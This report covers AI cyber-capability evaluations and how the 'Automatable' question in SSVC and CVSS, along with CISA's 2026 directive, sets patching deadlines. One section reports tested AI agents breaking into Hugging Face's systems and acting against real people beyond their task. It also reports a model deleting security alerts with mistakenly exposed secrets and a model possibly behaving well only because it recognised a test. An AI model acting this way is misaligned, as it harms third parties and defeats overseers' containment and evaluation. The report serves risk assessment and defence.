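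One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

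A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed the range in six of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Together, the results suggest a real improvement.

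Assessing a model before release is complicated because evaluators usually receive an unfinished version, and their result may be out of date before customers get the final one.

The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, so it leaves out most of the first four steps of the kill chain. The "reconnaissance" in its early stages means looking around inside a network, not finding victims. The range has no active defenders and few of the security tools that companies often use, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

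### Forecasting by trend

A developer or government that waits for test results has little time to prepare, so AISI also tracks how fast models are improving. It uses a set of shorter tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts completing over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. It then estimates each model's time horizon, as METR does, but at 80% reliability instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

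In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The change is larger than it may look, because the growth compounds:

- Doubling every 8 months means growing by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year.
- Doubling every 4.7 months means growing by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9, in a year.

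In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second. To check whether the newer estimate depended on any single model, AISI left out one model at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, on software tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so a forecaster would have expected an eight-hour model around August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 was completing five of them. The forecast was wrong by more than a year, although the comparison is rough because six tasks are too few to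 measure reliability well and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend when it came out.

AISI does not know whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It cannot tell from its current tasks, because the longest takes a human 12 hours and the best models complete nearly all of them. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, to keep results comparable with older models. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time for them.

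The trend correctly predicted rapid improvement, but a developer that used it to schedule new safeguards would have finished them too late. The trend also cannot predict when a model will reach High or Critical, because those thresholds concern attacks on protected systems and nobody knows how many minutes on AISI's tasks correspond to either one.

### A harder range

AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that blocks attacks automatically. The designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's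 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, since a model with a 78% success rate would achieve them only about 5% of the time.

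News reports emphasised GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took just over five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Either sum would be trivial for a criminal attacking a large company.

AISI gave the models an objective and control of the research network, but no advice on how to achieve the objective. This is one of the public tests closest to the second part of the Critical definition, in which a model devises a new attack from a general goal. The results also fit OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI had rated Sol as High and GPT-6 Astra as Critical three months earlier, and AISI's test, which OpenAI did not design, also found a difference between the two models.

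The fit is imperfect because Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. They did not have to break in from outside, so the result is no evidence that they could. AISI had also switched off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network had no employees, no cloud services and nobody watching for intruders. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests that start outside and inside the network.

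Other features of the test could make the result too low. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance could all help the models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

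### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in resulted from the kind of test that developers run to prevent harm, not from a customer misusing a released model.

OpenAI had not rated any model above High at that point. The incident is consistent with that rating, because a High model may already be able to automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Under High, the 2025 framework also mentions the danger of models getting past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain them. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the general risk, but its precautions during testing did not prevent the incident.

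A more specific warning had come in February. In two of the simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets that OpenAI's test equipment had exposed by mistake. In one, it used a secret to delete the security alerts blocking its progress. After OpenAI fixed the fault, the model kept trying similar things. OpenAI described this as "realistic but unintended tradecraft" and presented it among the signs of the model's skill. It was also evidence that an agent under test may attack whatever it can reach, including systems outside the task.

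After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. Based on later tests, it believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. But they would not have helped during this evaluation, because evaluators routinely switch such safeguards off to measure a model's full ability. A model can therefore be most dangerous during pre-release testing.

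OpenAI has since added a test for this behaviour. It gives a model some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and leaves tempting targets in the surrounding system. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but thezvi describes it as highly aware of being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may avoid the targets without being any safer elsewhere.

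AISI had the same problem as OpenAI. In August, it reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, beyond what their task allowed. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had given the agents internet access because real attackers would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is safer but removes a resource that an attacker's agent would normally have.

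### Attacks by outsiders

Attacks by criminals and spies seem to be the best test of a release decision. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has reported an AI-driven campaign against more than 460 targets. The Jakarta Post reported in December that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

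Such cases show that attackers use AI, but investigators can rarely use them to check a particular developer's judgement. To do so, they would need to know which model the attackers used, whether its safeguards were working, and which steps people carried out themselves. They would also need to count break-ins separately from targets, because an attacker who tries 460 organisations and gets into five has automated the attempts well but the exploitation badly.

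Statistics on many attacks avoid relying on one case, but they make it even harder to identify the cause. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes an average "time to exploit", which measures how long after a patch's release attackers first exploit the flaw. The average has become negative, meaning that exploitation came before the patch on average. This does not establish that AI now writes exploits faster than companies can release patches.

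An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, eight of them starting 20 days after the patch and the other two, which are zero-days, starting 30 days before it. The average time from patch to exploitation is (8 × 20 − 2 × 30) / 10, or 10 days. The next year, the only change is that attackers start exploiting the two zero-days 130 days before the patch. The average is now (8 × 20 − 2 × 130) / 10, or −10 days, although nobody has become any faster at exploiting a patched flaw.

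An AI agent that writes exploits from patches can cut those 20 days to almost zero, but not below zero, because it needs the patch to start. The average can fall below zero only if attackers exploit some flaws before their patches are released. AI may help attackers find more of those flaws. The average would also fall if investigators got better at spotting old attacks, if software makers took longer to release patches, or if more attackers bought zero-days from specialist companies.

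An analyst looking for AI's effect on one-day vulnerabilities should exclude zero-days and compare the time from patch to exploitation before and after capable models became available. The exploitation dates would still be uncertain. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that the earliest evidence of exploitation is often just the date a flaw was added to a catalogue, so faster cataloguing could be mistaken for faster exploitation.

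## Deciding whether one vulnerability is automatable

On 21 March, when Inkwell's maker announces the flaw, there are no known attacks. An analyst can still judge whether attackers could automate exploitation of the flaw, using the announcement, the patch and what she knows about how companies run the program. SSVC calls this judgement Automatable, and the answer is yes or no.

### The question and the evidence it needs

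CERT/CC words the question as "Can an attacker reliably automate creating exploitation events for this vulnerability?" The answer is yes only if attackers can reliably automate all four steps: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery and exploitation. The analyst can stop and answer no after finding one step that attackers can't reliably automate.

An analyst can judge a vulnerability automatable before anyone has written an exploit for it. According to CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable*, she should be able to "sketch" how the automation would work. Code that performs all four steps is sufficient evidence for a yes, but so is a plausible argument for each step. A yes is therefore an informed opinion about what attackers could do, and does not show that anyone has done it.

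The sketch has to account for ordinary defences on the network and the target machine, and describe typical installations instead of the worst ones. CERT/CC gives the example of software that runs on two million computers and is exposed to the internet on only two of them, by mistake. A scan might find those two, but the analyst should still answer no. An open port, where a computer accepts connections from outside, is not enough to show that attackers can automate the first three steps.

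An answer of "no" means that the analyst could not sketch a plausible path to automation with the information she had, not that automation is impossible. If she knows nothing relevant, CERT/CC recommends assuming "yes" as the safer answer. The boundary between these situations is unclear, because an analyst who has spent an hour on a one-paragraph announcement may not know whether she has failed to find a path or lacks the information to look for one.

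CISA's own guide to SSVC (2022) does not allow "unknown" as an answer. When information is missing, its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. If attackers have rarely automated attacks on a certain kind of software, a CISA analyst might answer "no" where CERT/CC would assume "yes".

### What can fail at each step

For each step, the table gives CERT/CC's example of why automation might fail and a question an analyst could ask to check for it.

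| Step | Why automation might fail | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Attackers cannot search for the vulnerable software on the network | Can a program find most installations? |
| Weaponization | A person may have to direct the preparation for each target | Can a program prepare the attack for many targets? |
| Delivery | The attack may need a channel that common security settings block | Can the attack reach the flaw on a typical network? |
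| Exploitation | Protections that are on by default make the exploit unreliable | Does the exploit usually work on a normal installation? |

CERT/CC gives randomising the layout of memory as an example of such a protection. ExploitGym left this and other defences off in its main experiment.

As a shortcut, CERT/CC also expects the answer to be yes if a flaw allows remote code execution (running the attacker's code on the target from another computer) or command injection (making a program carry out the attacker's commands). A clear failure at one of the four steps should override this expectation.

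CISA limits the same shortcut to flaws that an attacker can exploit without logging in. The difference matters for business software, where a flaw may let any registered user run code on the server. CERT/CC's shortcut suggests that such a flaw is automatable, while CISA's guide says that a required login usually prevents automation.

### Inkwell, which needs no login

Suppose anyone who opens Inkwell's web page can upload a document without logging in, and the flaw lets them run commands on the server. Most of Inkwell's customers leave the page open to the internet. The analyst considers the steps in order.

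- **Reconnaissance:** CISA suggests checking Shodan, a search service for internet-connected systems. The analyst finds thousands of Inkwell servers there, which is most of the copies the maker has sold. A program could compile the same list.
- **Weaponization:** Inkwell has three versions in common use, and a program can tell which one a server runs. Nobody has to study each company before attacking it.
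- **Delivery:** The page exists to accept documents from strangers, so ordinary firewalls let them through.
- **Exploitation:** The maker's announcement says that the flaw affects standard installations, and that the default protections do not prevent its use.

She answers yes, and the shortcut for remote code execution leads to the same answer. Exploitation is the weakest part of her sketch, because on 21 March her only evidence for it is the maker's statement. If researchers later show that the default protections stop nine attempts in ten, she will have to decide whether the exploit is still reliable, because CERT/CC's definition sets no success rate for "reliably". Analysts could reasonably disagree, since a program that succeeds on one server in ten would still break into the servers of hundreds of Inkwell's customers.

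### Lantern, which needs an existing account

Lantern, another fictional example, is a backup program that companies install on office computers. A flaw in Lantern lets anyone with an ordinary account on a computer gain administrator powers on that computer. Lantern does not accept connections from other computers.

The analyst stops at reconnaissance and answers no, because a scan from outside cannot show which computers have Lantern. Delivery would also have failed, because the attacker must already have access to the computer.

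The answer would be the same even if the exploit were easy to write and worked every time. For the same reason, an analyst would normally answer no for the Linux kernel flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

A second flaw can change whether the first is automatable. CERT/CC has a rule for a flaw, A, in systems that outsiders usually cannot reach. If attackers can reliably reach those systems through another flaw, B, and B is itself automatable, then they have automated the reconnaissance for A. The analyst must still check the remaining steps before judging A automatable. Similarly, CISA does not consider a login an effective barrier if another unpatched flaw easily gives a remote attacker a guest account.

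Suppose most computers with Lantern also run Inkwell. A program could break in through Inkwell and then use the flaw in Lantern to take full control. If the remaining steps also work automatically, the answer for Lantern changes to yes. If only a few of the computers with Lantern also run Inkwell, the program still can't break in to the typical Lantern installation, and the answer stays no.

The answer for Lantern now depends on how many companies have patched Inkwell, so the analyst should revisit it as more companies apply the patch. She should also name the flaw that completes the chain. Almost any system has some unpatched flaw that would give access to it, so an analyst who didn't name the flaw could label nearly every vulnerability automatable.

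### From Virulence to Automatable

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC, published the first version of SSVC in November 2019. That version called the question Virulence, with the answers "slow" and "rapid". The answer already depended on whether attackers could reliably automate the same four steps, and the example reasons for failure were nearly the same as today's.

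The new name came with version 2 in April 2021. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) explain in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* that they wanted a clearer, more direct term than a metaphor from epidemiology.

The old answers were also misleading, because an attack's speed doesn't show whether it is automated. A program can take a month to work through its list of targets, while a skilled person can break into one server by hand in five minutes.

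CISA's guide keeps some of the old meaning. It says that Automatable represents the "ease and speed" with which attackers can cause exploitation, and its relevant factors include the complexity of the attack and the code an attacker would have to write. Spring and colleagues, however, consider only whether attackers can automate exploitation, not how difficult the automation was to create.

Analysts could therefore disagree about whether a flaw is automatable if an expert team needs three months to write the exploit but anyone could then use the finished program. An analyst who follows Spring and colleagues would answer yes, while one who gives weight to the word "ease" in CISA's definition might answer no. The second analyst might have to reconsider if AI agents make such exploits easier to write.

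### How well analysts agree

A label is useful only if different analysts would usually give the same one. Spring and colleagues tested this in a small pilot of an early draft of SSVC. Six analysts each assessed nine real vulnerabilities, three each in safety-critical systems, regulated systems and general computing. They assessed each vulnerability twice, once as the supplier who writes the patch and once as the deployer who installs it.

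All six worked from the same fact sheets, so the pilot tested whether they understood the questions the same way, not whether they could find the same information. They answered independently, then met to discuss their disagreements, and anyone could change an answer.

Spring and colleagues used a statistic called Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among analysts. If *P* is the share of pairs of analysts who agreed and *C* is the share expected by chance, then kappa is (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

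| What the analysts decided | Possible answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: do attacks or a public proof of concept exist? | 3 | 0.807 |
| Technical impact: how much control does the attacker gain? | 2 | 0.679 |
| Exposure: how reachable is the system? | 3 | 0.480 |
| Portfolio value: how important is the product to its supplier? | 2 | 0.257 |
| Mission impact | 5 | 0.146 |
| Safety impact | 5 | 0.122 |
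| Final priority for the deployer | 4 | 0.295 |
| Final priority for the supplier | 4 | 0.226 |

The analysts agreed little on the Portfolio value question, which had a kappa of 0.257. If they had used both answers equally often, two of them would have agreed half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.257 would mean that they agreed about 63% of the time. Spring and colleagues replaced the question with one called Utility, which includes Automatable.

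The pilot therefore provides no figure for Automatable. Spring and colleagues revised several descriptions afterwards but did not run a new agreement test, so the 0.807 is not evidence that Automatable is reliable.

Exposure is probably a better guide, because answering either question requires judging how people deploy the software. If Automatable also had a kappa of 0.48, and yes and no were equally common, two analysts would disagree on about 26% of flaws. This is a guess, and the real figure could be lower, since Automatable has only two answers and CERT/CC now gives more guidance.

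There are also reasons to expect less agreement in practice. Five of the six analysts had helped write SSVC, and the reported figures were recorded after the discussion. In practice, analysts also have to find their own information. Spring and colleagues noticed in informal testing that people often disagreed because they had different ideas of the situation they were assessing. For Automatable, finding out how companies typically run a program can be most of the work.

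CVSS has similar problems despite its longer use. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some metrics inconsistently. In a follow-up with 59 of these users, 68% changed their severity ratings. Disagreement between two analysts may therefore partly reflect each analyst's own inconsistency.

In *Automating SSVC*, the security company VulnCheck reports that its automated system matched 88.9% of CISA's published yes labels and 92.3% of the no labels. It adds that when its staff checked the mismatches for all the SSVC questions, they often found inconsistencies in CISA's decisions. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

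Even at these match rates, many of VulnCheck's yes labels could contradict CISA's. If CISA had labelled 200 of 1,000 flaws yes, VulnCheck would agree on about 178 of them. It would also label yes about 62 of the 800 flaws that CISA had labelled no. About a quarter of VulnCheck's yes labels (62 of 240) would then contradict CISA's.

Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, asked four low-cost language models to label 384 vulnerabilities and compared the answers with CISA's. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the right labels without adding many wrong ones. The best F1 score for Automatable was 0.66, from Google's Gemini Flash 1.5, compared with 0.79 for Exploitation. All four models are now far behind the best available, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do. The study also treated CISA's labels as correct,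 so it cannot show how reliable they are.

Having a few specialists answer for everyone would help avoid conflicting labels. CERT/CC's *SSVC using Current Information Sources* argues that this could work for Automatable, because organisations that face similar attackers and use the same region of the internet can share an answer. CERT/CC thought paid analysts were more likely to provide such a service than an algorithm, though data from internet scans could help them with reconnaissance. CISA now publishes its answers for free through its Vulnrichment programme. Shared labels save each company work, but a mistake in one affects everyone who relies on it.

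### How useful the flaw is to an attacker

Automatable shows whether an attacker can repeat an attack with little effort, but not how much they gain each time. In CERT/CC's version of SSVC, analysts therefore combine it with Value Density, which describes how much an attacker gains control of in a single successful attack. Value is "diffuse" if each target holds little, like a phone or one person's email account, and "concentrated" if each holds a lot, like a database or a cloud provider's systems. As a rough test, an analyst can check whether professional operators run the systems, since they usually do when value is concentrated.

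Together, the two answers determine the flaw's Utility to the attacker:

| | Each target holds little (diffuse) | Each target holds a lot (concentrated) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers cannot automate the attack | Laborious | Efficient |
| Attackers can automate the attack | Efficient | Super effective |

An Inkwell server holds many customers' documents and has a professional administrator, so its flaw is rated "super effective". Lantern runs on ordinary office computers and its flaw is not automatable, so that flaw is rated "laborious".

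Spring and colleagues distinguish Utility from Exploitation in economic terms. Exploitation shows whether somebody has paid the initial cost of creating a reliable exploit. Utility concerns the cost and benefit of each further use. Inkwell's flaw has a Utility of "super effective" on 21 March even though no exploit exists.

The examples given by SSVC's designers also help with the conflict over logins. CVE-2019-9042 lets a logged-in user of a website management program run code. The designers rate it laborious, which implies a no for Automatable. CVE-2017-5638, a flaw in the web software Apache Struts, lets remote attackers run commands, and attackers were using it in March 2017. The designers rate it super effective, which implies a yes. So in at least one case, they did not treat a flaw that lets an attacker run code as automatable.

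Utility is "efficient" both for a flaw that a program could exploit on a million phones and for one that a skilled intruder would have to exploit by hand on a bank's database. Defenders may also need to tell these two cases apart. A company that wants to know whether it could be hit by a mass attack should look at the Automatable answer rather than Utility.

### CISA's 2022 decision tree

CISA's 2022 tree uses Automatable directly and leaves out Value Density. The analyst also assesses the state of exploitation, the technical impact, and the likely effect on essential services and public well-being, which is low, medium or high. The 36 possible combinations lead to four decisions:

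- **Track:** patch within the organisation's standard timeline.
- **Track\*:** do the same, but watch more closely for changes.
- **Attend:** involve supervisors and patch sooner than the standard timeline.
- **Act:** involve leadership as well and patch as soon as possible.

The other three answers can be combined in 18 ways. Changing Automatable from no to yes makes the decision more urgent in eight of those combinations and leaves its urgency unchanged in the other ten.

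| State of exploitation | Combinations of the other two answers | Combinations in which a yes adds urgency |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks or public proof of concept | 6 | 2 |
| Public proof of concept | 6 | 1 |
| Active attacks | 6 | 5 |

Automatable therefore matters mostly after attacks have begun. Before then, a yes raises the urgency in only three of 12 combinations, all of which involve a high impact on essential services or well-being.

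Suppose Inkwell's flaw gives an attacker total control of the software, and the impact on services and well-being is medium. The decision is Track on 21 March and Track\* after the proof of concept appears on 24 March, whether or not the flaw is automatable. The Automatable label therefore does not affect the decision during the nineteen days in which the administrator could have patched before attacks began. When attacks begin on 9 April, the decision becomes Act, but it would have been Attend if the flaw were not automatable.

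CISA may have good reason for this design. Attackers don't exploit most vulnerabilities, and an agency that rushed to patch every automatable one would have less time for those already being exploited. But an organisation that wants to act before the first attack would have to give the label more weight than the 2022 tree does.

### The same question in CVSS 4.0

The current version of CVSS also includes Automatable. CERT/CC's *Automatable (CVSS)* defines it as whether an attacker can automate exploitation "across multiple targets", and again refers to the four steps. The possible answers are yes, no and "not defined". CERT/CC intends the SSVC and CVSS versions to be interchangeable, apart from the extra "not defined" option.

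The SSVC and CVSS definitions may not always match. CERT/CC's *Correspondence between Automatable v2.0.0, Value Density v1.0.0, and CVSS v4* records that the SSVC team proposed both questions to the CVSS community, took its feedback, and then brought the changes back into SSVC. But CERT/CC decided not to promise to keep the two systems aligned, because an independent group maintains CVSS. An analyst who copies an answer from one system to the other should check that the definitions still match.

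CVSS gives a "wormable" flaw as an example of an automatable one, and CISA likewise suggests looking for barriers that would stop a worm. This test is helpful but can be too strict, because a worm has to run on each victim to spread from there. If a flaw only lets attackers copy a database, a worm couldn't use it to spread, but a program on the attacker's own computer could still carry out all four steps automatically against thousands of servers.

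Automatable is one of CVSS's supplemental metrics, which do not alter the score, according to *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Inkwell's flaw would get the same score whether the Automatable answer was yes, no or missing. A company that sorts its patches by CVSS score alone therefore gets no benefit from the answer.

### Why low Attack Complexity is not enough

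Attack Complexity, a CVSS metric that does affect the score, is easy to confuse with Automatable. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in CVSS version 3, Attack Complexity describes the conditions beyond the attacker's control that must exist for an attack to work. It is either low or high, and a high value lowers the score.

Lantern's flaw could have low Attack Complexity, because the exploit works every time for someone with an account, but the flaw is not automatable. A flaw with high Attack Complexity can also be automatable. Suppose a flaw in a web service can be exploited only while the server is busy. Attack Complexity could be high, because the attacker does not control how busy the server is. But a program could keep trying thousands of servers until each was busy enough, so an analyst might reasonably answer yes for Automatable.

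Spring and colleagues see closer links between automatability and other CVSS metrics. If an attacker can exploit a flaw over a network without privileges, delivery is probably automatable. They are more cautious about user interaction, which CVSS records when a victim has to do something, such as open a link. They say it usually makes success less certain but is not a firm barrier to automation. Most people click on links in emails as part of their normal work, so an attacker who sends enough emails can expect some successes without persuading anyone personally.

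In their comparison of scoring systems, Hellsten and colleagues calculated Automatable from CVSS scores, which already exist for many flaws. They counted a flaw as automatable if an attacker could exploit it over a network, with low complexity and no user interaction. This rule is quick and gives every analyst the same answer, but that answer can be wrong in both directions. The rule would classify a flaw that takes effect when someone opens an email as not automatable, even if an attacker could send the email to a million people automatically. It could classify a flaw that only a logged-in user can exploit as automatable, because the three conditions do not cover logins. It could also classify a flaw in software that companies run only on closed networks as automatable, because CVSS records that an attack can travel over a network, not whether outsiders can usually reach the software.

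## How the automatable answer sets a patching deadline

In CISA's 2022 decision tree, the Automatable answer makes little difference until attacks have begun. BOD 26-04, the directive CISA issued on 10 June 2026, gives the answer much more weight before attacks begin. If a flaw on a public server would give an attacker total control, an answer of yes cuts an agency's deadline for patching it from 14 days to three, even if CISA knows of no attacks.

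### Whom the directive binds and what it replaced

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) binds civilian executive-branch agencies but exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It covers systems that a company runs for an agency, but Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the company itself must comply only if its contract requires it. Agencies therefore have to review their contracts and decide which ones to change.

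The directive revokes two older ones, ExecutiveGov reported. BOD 19-02 covered systems reachable from the internet, and BOD 22-01, from 2021, covered flaws in KEV, CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. The security company Tenable describes the old approach as one deadline for every flaw in the catalogue, though there were exceptions. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, wrote in a post quoted by Federal News Network that it was "always a little mysterious" when a flaw got an unusual deadline, such as one day or seven. The new directive publishes the rule behind each deadline.

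AI plays a part in both of CISA's reasons for the change. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes two CISA officials who wrote that AI helps both researchers and attackers find flaws, "vastly increasing the pace at which new vulnerabilities are discovered". Agencies therefore have more to patch. They may also have less time to do it, because AI could help attackers exploit a flaw sooner after its patch comes out. CISA's Chris Butera said that defenders could not take weeks to patch systems "that can be autonomously exploited", according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Federal News Network reports that CISA announced the directive as one of the first results of an executive order on AI security President Trump had signed a week earlier.

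These reasons explain why CISA wanted some deadlines shorter, but none of the four factors that determine a deadline concerns AI. A flaw gets the same deadline whether attackers would automate its exploitation with an AI agent or a short script.

### Four factors and sixteen combinations

Each factor has two possible values. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines them as follows:

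- **Public exposure:** whether strangers can reach the vulnerable computer over a public network, such as the internet. Its physical location does not matter.
- **KEV listing:** whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue.
- **Exploit automation:** the Automatable question from SSVC.
- **Technical impact:** total if the exploit gives the attacker full control of the vulnerable software or reveals all the information on the system, and partial otherwise. An exploit that gives full control only on rare lucky attempts counts as partial.

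Of the four factors, only exposure depends on the computer rather than the flaw. An agency that runs the same program on two computers can therefore have two different deadlines for patching the same flaw.

The table gives the deadline for every combination, in pairs of rows that differ only in the Automatable answer. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the computer. "Triage" means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

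| In KEV | Publicly exposed | Technical impact | Automatable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | No | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | Yes | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | No | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Total | Yes | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | No | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | Yes | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | No | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | Yes | 3 days |
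| Yes | No | Partial | No | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | Yes | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | No | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | Yes | 3 days and triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | No | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | No | 3 days and triage |
| Yes | Yes | Total | Yes | 3 days and triage |

The deadlines are much looser for computers that outsiders cannot reach. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026), CISA says attackers inside a network mostly rely on weak settings and valid passwords, not on flaws in products. Patching does little to fix weak settings or stop an attacker who has a valid password.

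The Automatable question is slightly broader in the directive's text than in CERT/CC's version. The directive's wording is whether an attacker is "able to automate all the steps", without the word "reliably". An analyst who used only that text might answer yes for a flaw whose exploit can be automated but rarely works.

### What a yes changes

A yes shortens the deadline in six of the eight pairs, including all four pairs for unlisted flaws. In the 2022 tree, a yes raised the urgency in only three of the 12 combinations without active attacks. This comparison is rough because attackers may already be exploiting a flaw that CISA has not yet listed. Still, CISA now clearly gives the answer more weight before it knows of an attack.

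In the other two pairs, a yes changes nothing:

- **Listed, exposed, total impact.** The agency already has three days and must carry out triage. The directive has no stricter deadline, so a yes cannot make this one shorter.
- **Listed, not exposed, partial impact.** The KEV listing is enough by itself to bring the deadline down to 14 days. According to AFCEA, Butera said that the three-day deadline applies to flaws with three or more of the four attributes, meaning exposure, listing, automation and total impact. A yes would give this flaw only two.

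Butera's rule fits all 16 rows. A flaw with exactly two of the attributes has to be patched within 14 days, unless it is automatable and has total impact but is neither listed nor exposed, in which case the deadline is 60 days.

The other factors can be compared in the same way. Adding a flaw to KEV shortens the deadline in seven of eight pairs and adds triage in the eighth. Exposure shortens it in six pairs, the same number as Automatable, and changing the technical impact from partial to total shortens it in four. If all the combinations are equally common, an agency that is unsure about automation therefore risks a wrong deadline more often than one that is unsure about impact.

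Suppose a federal agency runs Inkwell on a public server and keeps a second copy on a closed network for training staff. The flaw gives an attacker total control of the program, and the time allowed starts with the announcement on 21 March. The deadlines are then:

| Copy of Inkwell | If the flaw is automatable | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Public server | 24 March | 4 April |
| Closed network | 20 May | Next upgrade |

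Attackers have a working exploit by 2 April and start using it on 9 April. Patching the public server by either deadline protects it, but the 4 April deadline leaves only five days to spare. BOD 22-01 would set no deadline until after the attacks began, because it covered only flaws that attackers had already exploited.

Deadlines can also change. If CISA adds the flaw to KEV on 12 April, the copy on the closed network must be patched by 15 April, with triage, if the flaw is automatable, and by 26 April if it is not. Agencies can also extend a deadline. Inside Privacy gives the example of taking a system off the internet, which would extend the deadline for Inkwell's public server from three days to 60.

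### Deadlines in October and November 2026

Agencies do not have to follow the whole table until 7 December 2026, but CISA has already used the directive to set deadlines for newly listed flaws. On 30 October it listed two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets staff connect to an office network remotely. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that agencies had until 2 November to fix one and carry out triage, and until 13 November to fix the other.

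CISA gave one date for each flaw, although exposure can differ from one computer to the next. It probably assumed that the computer was exposed, since the product exists to accept connections from outside. If so, the table implies that CISA judged the first flaw to have total impact, which means the Automatable answer did not affect its deadline. It also implies that CISA judged the second flaw to have partial impact and answered no for Automatable. If CISA had answered yes, agencies would have had three days to fix the second flaw instead of 14.

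Attackers had used both flaws as zero-days before CISA listed them, so no deadline could have protected the first victims. The triage matters because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

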